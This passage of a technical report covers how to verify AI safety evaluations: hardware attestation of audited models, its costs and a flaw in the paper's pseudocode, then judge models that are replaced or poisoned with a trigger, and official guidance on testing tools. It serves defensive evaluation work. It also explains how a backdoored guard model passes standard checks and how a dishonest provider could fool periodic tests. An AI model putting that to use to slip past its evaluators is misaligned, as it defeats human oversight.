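After the audit, a service that uses the same kind of hardware can show its users that they are talking to the audited model. The service shuts down if the hash of the loaded weights differs from the one in the audit.

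The paper sets six goals for the whole design.

| Goal | Meaning | How the design pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the weights and the model's code | Hashes computed inside the environment |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test | Hashes of the test code and data |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test stay secret | Encryption with a key that never leaves the environment |
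| Transparency | Anyone can check the software image and how to build it | Public image, build scripts and log |
| Statelessness | Nothing remains from an earlier user's session | A fresh environment with empty memory for each session |
| Output verifiability | Users can confirm that an answer came from the audited model | A signed attestation with each answer |

The paper's text says that the attestation covers the result, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately. If someone implemented the pseudocode literally, a genuine attestation could be paired with a different result, so this needs correcting before anyone builds the system.

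The parties also have to trust the company that provides the protected hardware, which is Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several companies, and each party could then choose which attestation to believe. But this would weaken secrecy, because a flaw in any one system could leak the weights and the prompts.

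The secrecy limits what outside readers can check, too. They get one overall number and hashes of a test they can't inspect, so they can confirm that two models were given the same test but not that its questions were sensible. They also can't read the answers that the judge marked as safe, where a hidden finding would be. A regulator with access to the test could examine the questions, but would need a different version of the protocol to see the answers.

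The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors because Amazon's protected environments did not support graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues compared the prototype with three unprotected setups.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Unprotected, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Unprotected, 8 cores, same hourly price as the protected setup | $3.01 | 3.54 |
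| Unprotected, graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

According to the paper, the protected setup cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor. The second figure is too low because it matches the cost of the unprotected four-core machine. The protected setup cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

For a small test, speed is a bigger obstacle than money. If a model gives 400 answers of 250 tokens each, the protected test takes about 15 hours and costs $5.80, while the graphics processor needs about 8 minutes. The prototype had too little memory for the full-precision model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version. They expect protected graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times, but they did not test this. At the time, such protection did not extend across several graphics processors, and the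 largest models need several.

### Verifiable evaluations in 2026

Later designs attest to more of what happens during a run. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) links each output to the weights, the inputs and the system prompt. The system prompt matters in safety tests because a safety-oriented prompt can make a model refuse more often. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* applies attestation to records of AI agents' actions. This can show that a particular outcome occurred while the machine was in a particular state, but not that the model would produce that outcome again.

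Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative to protected hardware. They can prove mathematically that a computation used a certain model without revealing the model, so nobody has to trust a hardware company. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) says they require a prohibitive amount of computation and treats protected hardware as the efficient option.

Testers of commercial models can rarely use either method. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but neither offers attested answers through its main AI model service, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Without the provider's help, a tester can periodically ask a hosted model the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this useful for detecting ordinary updates. It is much weaker against a dishonest provider, who could recognize the questions and keep the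 answers the same.

### A replaced judge and a judge that was always bad

Suppose a team uses an open judge model from the Hub in March and again in June. In between, somebody replaces the judge's weights, under the same name, with a version that misses half of all harmful answers. The tested model behaves as before, but its reported attack success rate falls from 15% to 7.5%.

In a second case, the judge's developer builds the same fault into the weights before signing and publishing them. The table shows which controls would reveal the problem in each case.

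| Control | Judge replaced under the same name | Judge bad when first signed |
|---|---|---|
| Loading by name | No | No |
| Pinning to the March commit or hash | Yes: the old weights load, or the run stops | No |
| Isolation | No | No |
| Bill of materials | Only if it lists the hash and somebody compares it | No |
| Signature | Yes, unless the attacker can sign as the developer | No |
| Provenance attestation | Yes, unless the attacker controls the usual build process | No |
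| Re-run with the judge loaded by name | Only if one run used the old judge and the other the new one | No |
| Regrading with a different judge | Possibly | Possibly |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if it covers the judge and somebody compares the hashes | No |

In the first case, pinning is the easiest and most dependable control, because it works even if the attacker has stolen the developer's signing identity. Unlike pinning, hardware attestation lets outsiders confirm which judge the team actually used. *Attestable Audits* does not mention a separate judge in its protocol, so the auditor would have to include the judge in the test code or data.

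In the second case, every control that compares files shows a match. Liu and Tsai describe the same limit for quantized models, where re-creating the quantized file from malicious original weights reproduces the malicious version.

Regrading the answers with another judge could detect tampering in both cases because it checks the verdicts. But judges that haven't been tampered with also disagree, so a gap between two judges is a reason for people to read the disputed answers, not proof of tampering. The team should regrade answers from the test itself. In the laboratory attack by Tong and colleagues, the poisoned guard model was as accurate as the clean one on ordinary items and failed only when the text contained a trigger, so checking it against a standard set of labeled examples would not have revealed the poisoning.

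### What official guidance asks of testing tools

Security agencies have published advice on AI supply chains, and other public bodies have published advice on testing AI models, but neither group says much about the security of the testing tools.

The US National Security Agency released guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026 (CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*). It is for organizations that develop, deploy or buy AI systems, and covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services (TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*). It has no separate category for harnesses or benchmarks, although a harness would count as software. New Zealand's NCSC, in its version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, tells readers to look for specific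 advice on the technologies they choose. Earlier data security guidance from CISA, the NSA and the FBI includes testing among the stages where data needs protection (CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary and lists its aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility.

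The International Network's guidance builds on that draft and is the most specific about tools. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's country is a member, as is the United States. The guidance asks testers to:

- keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge;
- record the model's version and provider, the commit hash of the test code, and settings such as prompt templates;
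- compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample;
- compare early results with published scores, in case a faulty chat template or heavy quantization has degraded the model;
- sandbox the test environment carefully and turn off internet access where the test does not need it.

These are good habits, and the human comparison is one of the few measures that could expose a judge that was bad from the start. But the guidance recommends sandboxing and disconnection mainly to stop models from cheating, not to protect the tester from malicious files. It does not recommend hashing the weights, datasets or packages, checking signatures, or keeping credentials off the machine. It recommends established harnesses such as Inspect but does not explain how to verify a copy. It also leaves out red-teaming. The UK AI Security Institute gives more practical security advice in Inspect's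 documentation, which warns users about remote code and logs from strangers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about results. According to the network's guidance, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility is hard to demonstrate without recording exact versions, so the code gives developers a reason to pin their artifacts. But reproducible results can still be wrong, because a compromised harness can produce the same error every time.
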